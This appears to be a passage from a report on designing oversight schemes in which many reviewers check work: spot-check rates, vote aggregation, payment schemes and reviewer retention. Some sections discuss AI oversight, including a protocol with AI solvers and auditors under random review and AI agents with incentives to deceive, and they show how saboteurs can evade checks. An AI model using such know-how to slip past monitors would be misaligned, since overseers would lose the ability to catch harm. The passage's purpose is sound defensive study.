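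The groups that the algorithm rejects are also worth checking. There are at most 1/α large groups, so it would take little work for an independent person to judge a few of the items on which a rejected group differs most from the chosen one. Colluding saboteurs and conscientious objectors can both form consistent groups, but the items on which they differ from the chosen group are likely to look very different.

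### Making careful work pay

Spot-checks also affect how people work, because participants know someone may check their answers. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found in a simulation with AI agents that a few random checks kept bad approvals close to zero, even when the agents had an incentive to deceive. Deterrence may work less well on people, particularly on a saboteur who is willing to lose the job to get one answer through.

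*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) works out how many spot checks are enough to deter shirking among students who grade each other's work. With some probability, a teaching assistant also grades the work, and the student earns a reward for agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. If checks are frequent enough, honest effort is each student's best strategy, whatever the others do. Rewarding students for agreeing with each other can't guarantee this, because they can all base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. The paper also shows that this method needs fewer teaching assistant grades than combining checks with rewards for agreement among students.

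Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give the lowest rate of checking that makes effort worthwhile. Applied to fragments of code that are sound or flawed, with flaws in the minority, it is

*x* = (*c* / *R*) / (*B* − *D*),

where *c* is the cost of careful reading, *R* is the reward for agreeing with the checker, *B* is the probability that the participant and the checker both find a flaw, and *D* is the probability that only the checker does. Suppose 30% of fragments are flawed, and participants and checkers are each right 95% of the time. Then *B* − *D* is 0.225. If careful reading costs 10 cents and the reward is $5, the designer has to check about 9% of answers.

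If only 1% of fragments are flawed, *B* − *D* is negative and no rate of checking works. Someone who always answers "sound" without reading agrees with the checker 94% of the time, while a careful participant agrees only 90.5%, because both she and the checker sometimes make mistakes. When harm is rare, rewarding agreement can therefore favour people who don't look for it.

Zarkoob and colleagues showed that making the rate of checking depend on the participant's answer reduces the checkers' work and makes honest effort worthwhile in more situations. In the example where 1% of fragments are flawed, suppose the designer checks every report of a flaw and 6% of the fragments that participants call sound. If participants get $20 when a check agrees with them and nothing otherwise, careful reading becomes their best strategy again.

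### Reviewing work that nobody flagged

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same pattern to train AI systems. Its protocol has an AI "solver" that answers questions, an AI "auditor" that looks for wrong answers, and a judge, who may be human.

1. The solver submits an answer or declines to give one.
2. The auditor flags the answer if it appears to be wrong.
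3. The judge reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ, chosen at random after the auditor has decided and without either AI system knowing.

A reviewed answer has one of four outcomes. A flagged answer is either a successful catch or a false alarm, and an unflagged answer is either a confirmed pass or an exposed miss. Not flagging an answer is risky for the auditor because the review can expose a miss.

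Suppose the auditor gains 1 point for a successful catch and loses 3 for a false alarm, and that the judge is always right. Without random review, the auditor loses nothing by staying silent, so flagging is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be wrong. An auditor that is never that sure will never flag anything. Suppose instead that the judge reviews a random 10% of unflagged answers and the auditor loses 40 points for each exposed miss. Staying silent on a wrong answer then loses the auditor 4 points on average, so flagging is worthwhile if the answer is more than 37.5% likely to be wrong.

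In decomposed oversight, participants would take the auditor's place and their objections would be the flags. If any objection in the running example sent a job to the judge, the judge would receive about 970 jobs a week, including 11 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewing 5% of the rest would add about 450, for a total of roughly 1,420. At an hour each, the reviews would occupy about 36 people full time.

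The judge would find a harmful job among those 450 less than once every two weeks. Random review at this rate stops little harm directly, but it gives an estimate of how many harmful jobs the participants miss. Since the judge sees one in 20 unflagged jobs, each harmful job found represents about 20 that participants missed. An estimate from a single week is very noisy, because the judge would find none in 64% of weeks. Over a year the judge would find about 23, enough for a rough estimate of the 460 or so missed.

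Agarwal and colleagues warn that random review doesn't guarantee honesty. The penalties have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the judge has to condemn wrong answers more often than right ones. They analysed this protocol mathematically, but their experiments used a simpler one, with automatic tests to show whether each program worked.

The rewards also depend entirely on the judge's verdict. If the judge shares the designer's mistake about the access log, an objection to the deletion counts as a false alarm, and a participant who says nothing gets a confirmed pass. Random review exposes silence about a harm only if the judge can recognise the harm, so the judge needs to be as independent of the designer as any other checker.

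## Combining answers when the lone dissenter may be right

Trusted checkers can review only part of the work, so an aggregation rule still determines the final answer for most jobs. Many standard rules treat an answer far from the others as probably wrong, but when a harm is hard to see, the outlying answer may come from the only person who saw it.

### How robust statistics treats an outlier

Statisticians have long had to deal with measurements that don't belong with the rest, such as a number with a misplaced decimal point. In 1964 Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, described the problem with a contamination model. Most observations, a share 1 − ε, come from a well-behaved distribution *G*. The rest, a share ε, come from another distribution *H*, which can be anything. The data as a whole then follow

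(1 − ε)*G* + ε*H*,

and a robust estimator should stay close to the centre of *G* whatever *H* looks like.

An estimator's breakdown point is, roughly, the largest share of corrupted values it can withstand without letting someone move the estimate as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single huge value can move it any distance. The median, or middle value, withstands corruption of almost half the data. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, and that share is its breakdown point.

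*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates the appeal of the median with a competition to guess the weight of an ox. About 800 people entered, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds, only nine pounds too high. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median.

Suppose five reviewers rate how harmful a job is, from 0 to 10. Four give it 1, 1, 2 and 2. The fifth has noticed that the job sends patients' files to an outside address, and she gives it 9. The table compares the results with what they would be if she had noticed nothing and given it 2.

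| Rule | Result if she gives 2 | Result if she gives 9 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 20% |
| Median | 2 | 2 | just under 50% |
| Highest rating | 2 | 9 | 0 |

The median and the trimmed mean discard her warning. Her rating does raise the mean, but if the designer halts jobs at 5, even a 10 from her would not be enough to halt this one. The mean also encourages exaggeration because, as Dietrich and List explain, anyone who thinks the average is too low can raise it by overstating their own view. Nobody gains by exaggerating under the median, but in this case the reviewer's honest rating doesn't change the result either.

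The contamination model works as intended here, but it estimates the wrong quantity, which is what a typical reviewer sees. If most reviewers miss a harm, *G* describes the reviewers who missed it, and the truthful high score counts as contamination.

Trimming also has a strong theoretical justification against saboteurs, under certain conditions. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider *n* experts who each report yes or no, of whom *k* are saboteurs who know the truth and collude. The designer wants an estimate that does as well as possible in the worst case, measured by its average distance from the truth. If saboteurs are a small enough share of the group, the best method is to discard the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest. With five reviewers and one suspected saboteur, the estimated chance of harm is:

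- 0 if nobody objects or one person does
- 1/3 if two people object
- 2/3 if three do
- 1 if four or five do

A designer who fears one saboteur discards the highest and lowest reports, so a lone objection has no effect. Guarding against two saboteurs means discarding two reports from each end, which leaves only the median.

The proof assumes that when a single expert says "yes," the answer is more likely yes than no. In the running example, only about 1.5% of objections are correct, so the result doesn't apply. The proof also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Guo and Kong tested their methods on 100 image classifiers, most of which were right about 85% of the time, and a simple majority vote did nearly as well as the best rule. Reviewers who miss 85% of harmful jobs are wrong on those jobs about as often as most of the classifiers were right.

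The median has a similar requirement. According to Dietrich and List, it becomes reliable in large groups if each person has a more than 50% chance of not underestimating the true value, and the same for not overestimating it. When people tend to err in one direction, a quantile rule can correct for this by taking the value at another position in the ordering, such as the second-highest. The two chances then only have to add up to more than 100%. In the running example, 98% of reviewers don't overestimate a harmless job and 15% don't underestimate a harmful one, for a total of 113%. Taking the first percentile, which worked best for Ought's claim trees, is also a quantile rule.

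A large enough group could identify harmful jobs well if the designer halted any job to which at least, say, 7% of reviewers objected. With 100 reviewers per job, this rule would flag almost all 20 harmful jobs and only about 40 harmless ones. However, it would require a million reviews a week instead of 50,000, and these estimates depend on the reviewers judging independently.

### One, two or three objections

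With five reviewers, choosing a quantile means choosing how many objections it takes to flag a job. All five stay silent about a harmful job with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%, and about a harmless one with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. If one objection is enough, the scheme therefore flags 56% of harmful jobs and almost 10% of harmless ones. The table gives the weekly numbers for this rule and two stricter ones, and its last two columns cover variations explained below.

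| Objections needed | Harmful jobs flagged (of 20) | Harmless jobs flagged (of 9,980) | Harmful jobs flagged if only specialists recognise the harm | Harmless jobs flagged if 5% of reviewers object to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 959 | 5.6 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 38 | 0.7 | 413 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 29 |

Majority rule gives the right answer on about 99.8% of jobs, the same accuracy as never flagging anything, and it flags a harmful job only about once every two weeks.

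The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful job compared with halting a harmless one. The next table adds up the losses from both errors over an average week, counting each needless halt as one unit. It assumes that flagging a harmful job exposes the harm.

| Cost of a missed harm | One objection | Two objections | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless halts | 1,048 | 205 | **195** |
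| 50 needless halts | 1,403 | **874** | 974 |
| 500 needless halts | **5,396** | 8,390 | 9,735 |

Among these rules, majority is best if a missed harm is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless halt. Requiring two objections is best between 14 and 118 times, and requiring one is best above that. The figure of 118 is higher than the earlier 66.5 because it includes the other four reviewers' silence, which is weak evidence that the job is harmless. If a halt means a $100 check, acting on a lone objection is worthwhile when a missed harm would cost more than about $11,800.

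These figures assume that every reviewer has the same chance of recognising a harm. Suppose instead that recognising it takes knowledge that only 5% of reviewers have. These specialists object to a harmful job 90% of the time, while everyone else objects 2% of the time, as they would to a harmless job. On average, a reviewer objects to a harmful job only 6.4% of the time. The one-objection rule flags about half as many harmful jobs as before, and the two-objection rule about a fifth as many. The drop is larger for rules that require more objections because two specialists rarely review the same job. In 77% of cases, none of the five reviewers is a specialist.

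A designer who knows which reviewers are specialists can do much better by assigning one to every job and halting the job whenever that specialist objects. This would flag 18 of the 20 harmful jobs and about 200 harmless ones. If there are 100 reviewers, the five specialists would each have to review 2,000 jobs a week instead of 500. That is too many, but if only a quarter of jobs touch on their field, they can review all of those without exceeding their usual 500.

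Saboteurs make rules that require more objections more attractive. If 5% of reviewers object to every job, the one-objection rule halts 3,000 harmless jobs a week, or 30% of the total. Requiring two objections cuts this to 413, but it also misses most of the harmful jobs that the one-objection rule would flag. The designer may do better to find the saboteurs, who are easy to spot because they object to everything.

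### Learning whose objections to trust

Counting rules treat every objection alike. If the designer keeps records of past answers, she can also consider who objected. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates each participant's error rate separately for each true class. In oversight, this means estimating how often someone objects to harmful jobs and how often she objects to harmless ones.

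The model doesn't need to know the right answers. It estimates them along with the error rates:

1. Guess which jobs are harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each participant's answers with these guesses to estimate her two rates.
3. Use everyone's rates to recalculate the probability that each job is harmful.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that, according to these estimates, a privacy lawyer among the five reviewers objects to 60% of harmful jobs and 1% of harmless ones, while each of the other four objects to 5% of harmful jobs and 2% of harmless ones. If only the lawyer objects, the odds that the job is harmful rise from 1 to 499 to about 1 to 9. If only one of the others objects, the odds fall to about 1 to 542, because the four approvals, mainly the lawyer's, outweigh the objection. Both jobs have one objection and four approvals,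 so any rule that only counts votes would treat them the same.

Learning these rates is difficult when harm is rare. In the running example, a reviewer with 500 jobs a week sees one harmful job on average. Even if the designer later found out which jobs were harmful, it would take about 20 weeks to estimate the lawyer's 60% to within roughly 11 percentage points. Without that information, the model has to rely on agreement. A majority vote at the start would classify as harmless nearly all the jobs that only the lawyer objects to, and count her objections as mistakes. Later rounds can correct this if other reviewers sometimes join her. If nobody ever does, the answers alone can't show whether she has rare knowledge or objects too much.

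Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) study this kind of problem, in which the rarest label matters most, in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*. Their motivating case is inspection for rare defects. They point out that calling a participant reliable or unreliable is too simple, because she may be good at recognising both the common class and the rare one, only one of them, or neither. They call someone who is good only at the rare class a "minority-class specialist".

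They also prove when majority voting still finds the rare class. For each class, let *g* be the share of participants who label it correctly with a probability above ½ + δ. The remaining share, *b*, are right at least a fraction *U* of the time. If participants err independently, a majority vote becomes reliable as the group grows, provided that for every class

*g*(1 + 2δ) + 2*bU* > 1.

Dividing both sides by two makes the condition easier to interpret, because *g*(½ + δ) + *bU* is a lower bound on the group's average accuracy for that class. The condition therefore guarantees that participants are right more than half the time on average, on both harmful and harmless jobs. In the variation above, specialists are right about harmful jobs 90% of the time and everyone else 2%, so about 55% of reviewers would have to be specialists to meet the condition, rather than 5%. In the original running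 example, average accuracy is only 15%.

To do better than majority voting, Singer and colleagues extend the Dawid–Skene approach, which ignores the fact that some items are harder than others. In their model, CC-Rasch, the probability that participant *r* correctly labels item *i* of class *k* is

σ(α − β), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

α is the participant's ability with that class, and β is the item's difficulty. If α equals β, she has a 50% chance of being right, and if α is higher by 1, she has a 73% chance. Each participant has a separate α for each class, so the model can represent someone who is good only at finding harm. The model also pulls each estimate towards the group's average. This makes the estimates for people with short records more stable, but it probably understates a specialist's ability until she has answered many questions.

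CC-Rasch was tested on 33 datasets of human labels, on subjects such as medical text, product matching and bird photographs, and the reported averages cover 27 of them. On the 16 datasets with two classes, CC-Rasch found 86% of the rare class, compared with 73% for majority voting and 81% for Dawid–Skene. PLAT, an earlier method designed for imbalanced data, also found 86%. On the 11 datasets with more classes, CC-Rasch found 72%, Dawid–Skene 69% and majority voting 66%. The gap between CC-Rasch and majority voting was wider on the three most imbalanced of these, at 37% to 19%, but three datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

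The model often finds more of the rare class by raising more false alarms. On a product-matching dataset with three answers per item, it found 83% of the rare class, compared with 64% for Dawid–Skene. But its F1 score, which also falls when a method raises false alarms, was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Dawid–Skene. This may be a good trade when a missed harm is much worse than a needless check. No method can recover information that participants never supplied, though. On one spam dataset, all six methods found the same 10% of the rare class, even with about 23 answers per item.

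Decomposed oversight would be a harder test because harmless jobs in the running example are 499 times as frequent as harmful ones, whereas the common class in the most imbalanced of the 33 datasets was 19 times as frequent as the rare one. The model also assumes that participants' abilities stay the same. A saboteur can exploit this by objecting accurately for months until her record is trusted, then objecting to a harmless job to block it, or staying silent about a harmful one so that her silence counts heavily in its favor.

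### The "surprisingly popular" rule

A designer without long records can ask participants both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The rule proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them also expect most people to say yes. The predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. This makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both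 groups are about equally confident.

The theory behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 60% would say so if it weren't. People know both percentages but not which world they are in.

1. If both worlds seem equally likely at first, someone who leans towards yes gives the first world a probability of 60%. She predicts that 78% of people will say yes.
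2. Someone who leans towards no gives the first world a probability of 20%, and predicts 66%.
3. In the real world, where 60% say yes, the average prediction is about 73%. The actual share is lower, so the rule picks "no".

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) gives a short proof that this always works in a large enough group of honest people who reason this way. Every prediction is a weighted average of the shares in the two worlds, so it lies between them. The actual share in a large group is close to one end of that range, and whether it is above or below the predictions shows which world is real.

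Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Their study of art prices is the closest to oversight. Professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000, and they tended to guess low because they knew that such works are rare. For a $100,000 work, an average professional was right 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

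Later results are mixed. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 answers from 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Adding predictions made the group's ranking much more accurate, and in one version of the task raised its correlation with the true ranking from 0.41 to 0.92.

The "surprisingly popular" rule has helped less with forecasts. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues had students predict American football games. The rule was right 51% of the time and majority voting 54%. Among students who did well on a football quiz, the figures were 60% for the rule and 59% for majority voting. In election predictions, the rule beat majority voting by 83% to 80% among people who did well on a politics quiz, but lost by 72% to 77% among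 people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics. A designer who wants to give experts more weight should therefore test people's knowledge rather than rely on how they rate it themselves.

The rule may add nothing if the reviewers are AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proved that for small groups of language models with different abilities, the right answer's average lead is no larger under the rule than under majority voting. The paper suggests that such models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects. The proof assumes that each model does at least as well as guessing and that every answer is equally likely to be right, so it doesn't directly cover rare harms.

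### Whether it would find a lone objector

MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* quotes Prelec's rough summary of the idea: "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention." The running example is less encouraging for a lone objector than this summary suggests.

A reviewer who knows the rates in the example would predict that about 2% of reviewers will object, whether she objects herself (2.2%) or not (2.0%), because harm is so rare that even an objector thinks the job is probably harmless. With five reviewers, one objection is 20% of the answers, far above the prediction. The rule therefore flags every job with even one objection, which means it flags the same 11 harmful and 959 harmless jobs as the simplest rule in the table.

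A larger group doesn't fix this unless it is enormous. Clearing 98% of harmless jobs would take more than a million reviewers per job. With 100 reviewers, three objections are enough to exceed the prediction, and 32% of harmless jobs would receive at least three by chance. The predictions are only slightly above the 2% of reviewers who object to a harmless job, so chance variation easily hides the difference. The guarantee for large groups is correct but has little practical use for harms this rare.

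Predictions may still help the designer interpret an objection. Someone who has misread a fragment may expect others to object too, while someone who knows an obscure fact may expect to be alone. The designer could give priority to objectors who expect to be alone. Nobody appears to have tested this in oversight, and a saboteur could easily claim to expect no support.

Participants can also manipulate the rule through their predictions. Suppose one of five reviewers truthfully objects to a harmful job, while a saboteur stays silent and predicts that everyone will object. If the other four each predict that about 2% will object, the average prediction rises to almost 22%. The actual share of objections is 20%, so objecting is no longer surprisingly popular and the harmful job passes. To block a harmless job, a saboteur only has to object.

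Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging false predictions with a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards people for accurately predicting how others will answer and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This may work on someone who cares about the money, but a saboteur may care more about the sabotage.

Schoenebeck and Tao instead compare the actual share of answers with the median prediction. In the example above, the median stays at about 2% despite the saboteur's extreme prediction, so the truthful objection counts. A robust statistic like the median works well here because predictions about other people don't contain the warning. The full version of their method also makes honest answers the best strategy for everyone in a large group, including people who want one outcome regardless of the facts. But it requires everyone to know how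 many such people there are. A designer who faces hidden saboteurs doesn't know this, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that the requirement can't simply be dropped.

### Comparing the rules

The last table compares the rules for a job with five reviewers. It assumes that saboteurs want to block a harmless job and that reviewers who don't notice a harm stay silent.

| Rule | What it assumes | Saboteurs it survives | Truthful objectors it needs |
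|---|---|---|---|
| One objection | A missed harm costs more than 118 needless halts | 0 | 1 |
| Two objections | A missed harm costs between 14 and 118 needless halts | 1 | 2 |
| Majority or median | Most reviewers recognise a harm | 2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean (one report from each end), halting on any result above zero | At most one saboteur, and an objection is more likely right than wrong | 1 | 2 |
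| Dawid–Skene or CC-Rasch | Past error rates are well estimated and still hold | 0 if the saboteur has a strong record | 1 with a strong record, more without |
| Surprisingly popular, average prediction | Reviewers predict honestly and know how often others object | 0 | 1, or 2 if a saboteur inflates her prediction |
| Surprisingly popular, median prediction | Most reviewers predict honestly | 0 | 1 |

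A counting rule that withstands k saboteurs always needs k + 1 objectors, as the impossibility argument implies. Dawid–Skene and CC-Rasch can improve on this when reviewers' records are informative, because they use evidence from outside the job. But they make a trusted reviewer a more valuable target for bribery.

A designer can use one rule to decide which jobs deserve a check and another to decide which to check first. In the running example, about 42 jobs a week receive two or more objections, and roughly one in 13 of these is harmful. Another 928 receive exactly one, and roughly one in 119 of these is harmful. Checking the first group first finds three harmful jobs quickly, but the second group contains almost eight more, so a designer who runs out of time after the first group misses most of the harmful jobs that reviewers noticed. Reviewers' records can help order the second group,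 with the privacy lawyer's objections near the top. A few checks should still go to randomly chosen objections from people without a strong record, since otherwise someone with rare knowledge would have no way to build a record.

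## Paying and keeping participants without weeding out objectors

An aggregation rule can count only the objections participants make, and whether they object depends partly on their pay and job security. Because known answers exist for only a few subtasks, a designer may be tempted to reward participants for agreeing with each other. A participant who is the only one to see a harm would then earn less by reporting it.

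### Payment for agreement

Suppose the designer compares each reviewer's answer with that of one other reviewer, chosen at random, and pays her $1 if they match.

| | The other reviewer approves | The other reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| **She approves** | $1 | $0 |
| **She objects** | $0 | $1 |

Suppose a reviewer in the running example is certain that a job is harmful but knows that others object to harmful jobs only 15% of the time. On average, she earns 15 cents by objecting and 85 cents by approving. Objecting pays better only if she expects the other reviewer to object more than half the time, and her own objection is least needed in those cases.

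Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, and gives a harmless example of the same problem. In a game that pays two people for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

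### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a solution called peer prediction, which pays a participant according to how well her answer predicts someone else's, rather than whether the two match. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones.

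1. A buyer has a bad experience. The next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good one, so payment for agreement would encourage her to report a good experience.
2. Under peer prediction, the system turns her report into a forecast. If she reports a bad experience, it gives the next buyer a 54% chance of a good one. If she reports a good experience, it gives 71%.
3. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the next buyer reports. Honesty scores −0.69 on average and lying scores −0.75. (Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentive.)

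Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only dishonest participant. The proof assumes that the designer and the participants agree on all the probabilities, that experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that participants want to maximise their average payment. Lehmann notes that such schemes also assume that people don't care what happens to the information they provide. Saboteurs and conscientious objectors do care, although an objector needs no payment to tell the truth as long as she doesn't lose too much by doing so.

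The designer can apply the idea to the running example by raising the reward for two matching objections. But objectors and other reviewers expect almost the same share of objections (2.19% and 2.02%), so honesty pays for both groups only if the reward is between about $44.60 and $48.40. At $46.50, a reviewer in either group gains about four cents by being honest.

Participants can also earn more by ignoring the jobs. Each earns about 98 cents per job if everyone is honest, $1 if everyone approves everything unread, and $46.50 if everyone objects to everything. Economists call the last two outcomes uninformative equilibria, because nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the answers contain no information about the jobs.

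*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) redesigns the payments so that honesty has the highest expected payoff. But it doesn't remove the weakness Gao and colleagues found in student grading. They proved that if participants can coordinate on something easy to see, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty pays best.

The scheme also accepts only a yes or a no, even though people's impressions come in degrees. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that people whose view is close to the boundary between two answers may gain by misreporting it. In oversight, a reviewer with a mild suspicion may therefore have an incentive to misreport it.

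### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know the probabilities, because it uses the same predictions as the surprisingly popular rule. According to Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, each answer then scores

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

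where the average is a geometric mean.

The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who exaggerates her tax deductions probably thinks the practice is more common than honest taxpayers think it is. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will admit to it, so admitting it is her best answer.

This could reward a minority of objectors well. When a large group reviews a harmful job in the running example, 15% object and the average prediction is about 2%, so each objection scores 2.0 and each approval scores −0.14. On a harmless job, an objection scores about −0.01. But the theory assumes a group so large that one answer barely changes the shares. With five reviewers, a lone objection is 20% of the answers, so it always exceeds the prediction and scores about 2.3 whether or not the job is harmful. A shirker could therefore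 profit by objecting to everything.

Weaver and Prelec also doubt that real people meet the theory's other conditions. The theory requires that everyone start with the same beliefs and that people who share an opinion make the same prediction. In practice, their predictions vary considerably.

### What happened when people tried these schemes

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested a form of peer prediction with a Halloween game on Mechanical Turk. Three players each secretly received a sweet from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears, and reported to a clown which it was. One type of house gave out mostly M&M's and the other mostly gummy bears. The clown paid a player $1.50 if that player and a randomly chosen other player both reported M&M's, $1.20 if both reported gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents if they disagreed. Honest players could expect 91 cents a round.

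Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Fewer than 4% of games ended with everyone being honest. In another version, both kinds of agreement paid the same, and players settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet, in 36% of games. The more common answer in oversight is "safe", so reviewers would probably settle on that if both kinds of agreement paid equally.

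Another version, with four players, paid very little when everyone gave the same report. This stopped players from coordinating, but they didn't settle on honest reporting in any of the games. When players received a flat 90 cents a round and played alone, two thirds were honest throughout. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, though, so the experiment shows that people can stay honest on flat pay but doesn't show that flat pay will make them read code carefully.

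Weaver and Prelec had more success with the truth serum. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Participants who knew that the top third of truth-serum scores would earn $25 claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group did, even when they also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

However, the instructions told these participants that honesty would raise their scores. Lehmann points out that most tests of the truth serum do this, so they mainly show that people respond to being told so. The claim may be false if other participants are dishonest, and people who discover this may stop trusting the designer. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores without any explanation and still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is better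 evidence for the scoring itself, but Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these schemes for practical use yet.

One simpler alternative is to pay participants for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. In a trial that Lehmann describes, with 1,284 people from Prolific, participants paid this way were more accurate than those on flat pay and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcomes. A designer could similarly pay reviewers for predicting an expert panel's verdict, but a reviewer with rare knowledge would still have to guess whether the panel shared it.

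### Rejection and dismissal in crowd work

Clients on Mechanical Turk could reject finished work without giving a reason, keeping the work and paying nothing. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers had written about the platform's terms, and 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. Rejection also lowered a worker's approval rating, which clients used to decide who could take their tasks. In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2013) observed that workers had no equivalent official rating of clients.

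Many workers responded cautiously, avoiding unfamiliar clients and choosing short tasks with concrete criteria. One used a character counter to make sure an answer exceeded the minimum length by 50 characters. Someone working this way would probably approve a doubtful fragment rather than risk an argument with the client.

Workers can be quick to report a problem when they expect the report to help. When McInnis and colleagues accidentally launched a broken task, 36 workers emailed them within minutes. But those workers were reporting a technical fault, and accusing a client of doing harm is more dangerous.

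This evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon plans to close on 30 September 2026, according to Kauffman (2026) in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. But newer platforms also leave workers insecure. Bianet reports that on some of them an AI avatar interviews applicants and assesses their speech and pacing, and that many of those hired describe an opaque, automated system.

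In the clearest recent cases of dismissal, people made the decision, not automatic systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes contractors who lost their places on projects because reviewers suspected them of using AI. Under the guidelines, reviewers could not use automatic AI detectors, which were deemed unreliable, or explain their suspicions, since this would help people hide their AI use. Such secrecy makes sense against cheats, but a contractor dismissed soon after objecting to a task couldn't tell whether the objection was the real reason.

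Designers do need some way to remove people. In the same article, a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Objectors may also fear for their colleagues. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed Grace (a pseudonym), who worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to Meta. After a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate recordings, Grace says, managers started hunting for the leaker and threatened to "deal with" them. Meta later ended the work, and Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant. Grace says staff heard that the newspaper's report was the cause.

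### How a retention rule removes objectors

To see how much a retention rule can change the group, suppose 20 of the 100 reviewers in the running example are watchful. They object to 55% of harmful jobs and 6% of harmless ones, while the other 80 object to 5% and 1%. The averages across all 100 are still 15% and 2%.

At the end of each month, the designer removes the ten reviewers who agreed with the majority least often and hires ten new people, two of them watchful. The majority almost always approves, so disagreeing with it nearly always means objecting. In a month of 2,000 reviews, a watchful reviewer objects about 120 times and an ordinary one about 20 times. The ten people removed in each of the first two months are therefore all watchful.

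| | Watchful reviewers | Chance that a reviewer objects to a harmful job | Harmful jobs with at least one objection (of 20 a week) | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 15% | 11.1 | 2.0% |
| After one month | 12 | 11% | 8.8 | 1.6% |
| After two months | 4 | 7% | 6.1 | 1.2% |
| After three months or more | 2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1.1% |

Within three months, the scheme detects fewer than half as many harmful jobs as before. The designer, who sees only the last column, would think quality had improved. Shirkers who approve everything are the least likely to be removed, because they almost never disagree with the majority.

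If the 20 people had been objecting at random, the same rule would have improved the group. The designer can't distinguish the two cases from agreement alone, so she needs independent checks of the jobs they objected to. Even then, she shouldn't judge reviewers only by their false objections. Compared with an ordinary reviewer, a watchful one catches about two more harmful jobs a month and makes about 100 more false objections. If nobody else would have caught those jobs, keeping the watchful reviewer is worthwhile when a missed harm is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless halt.

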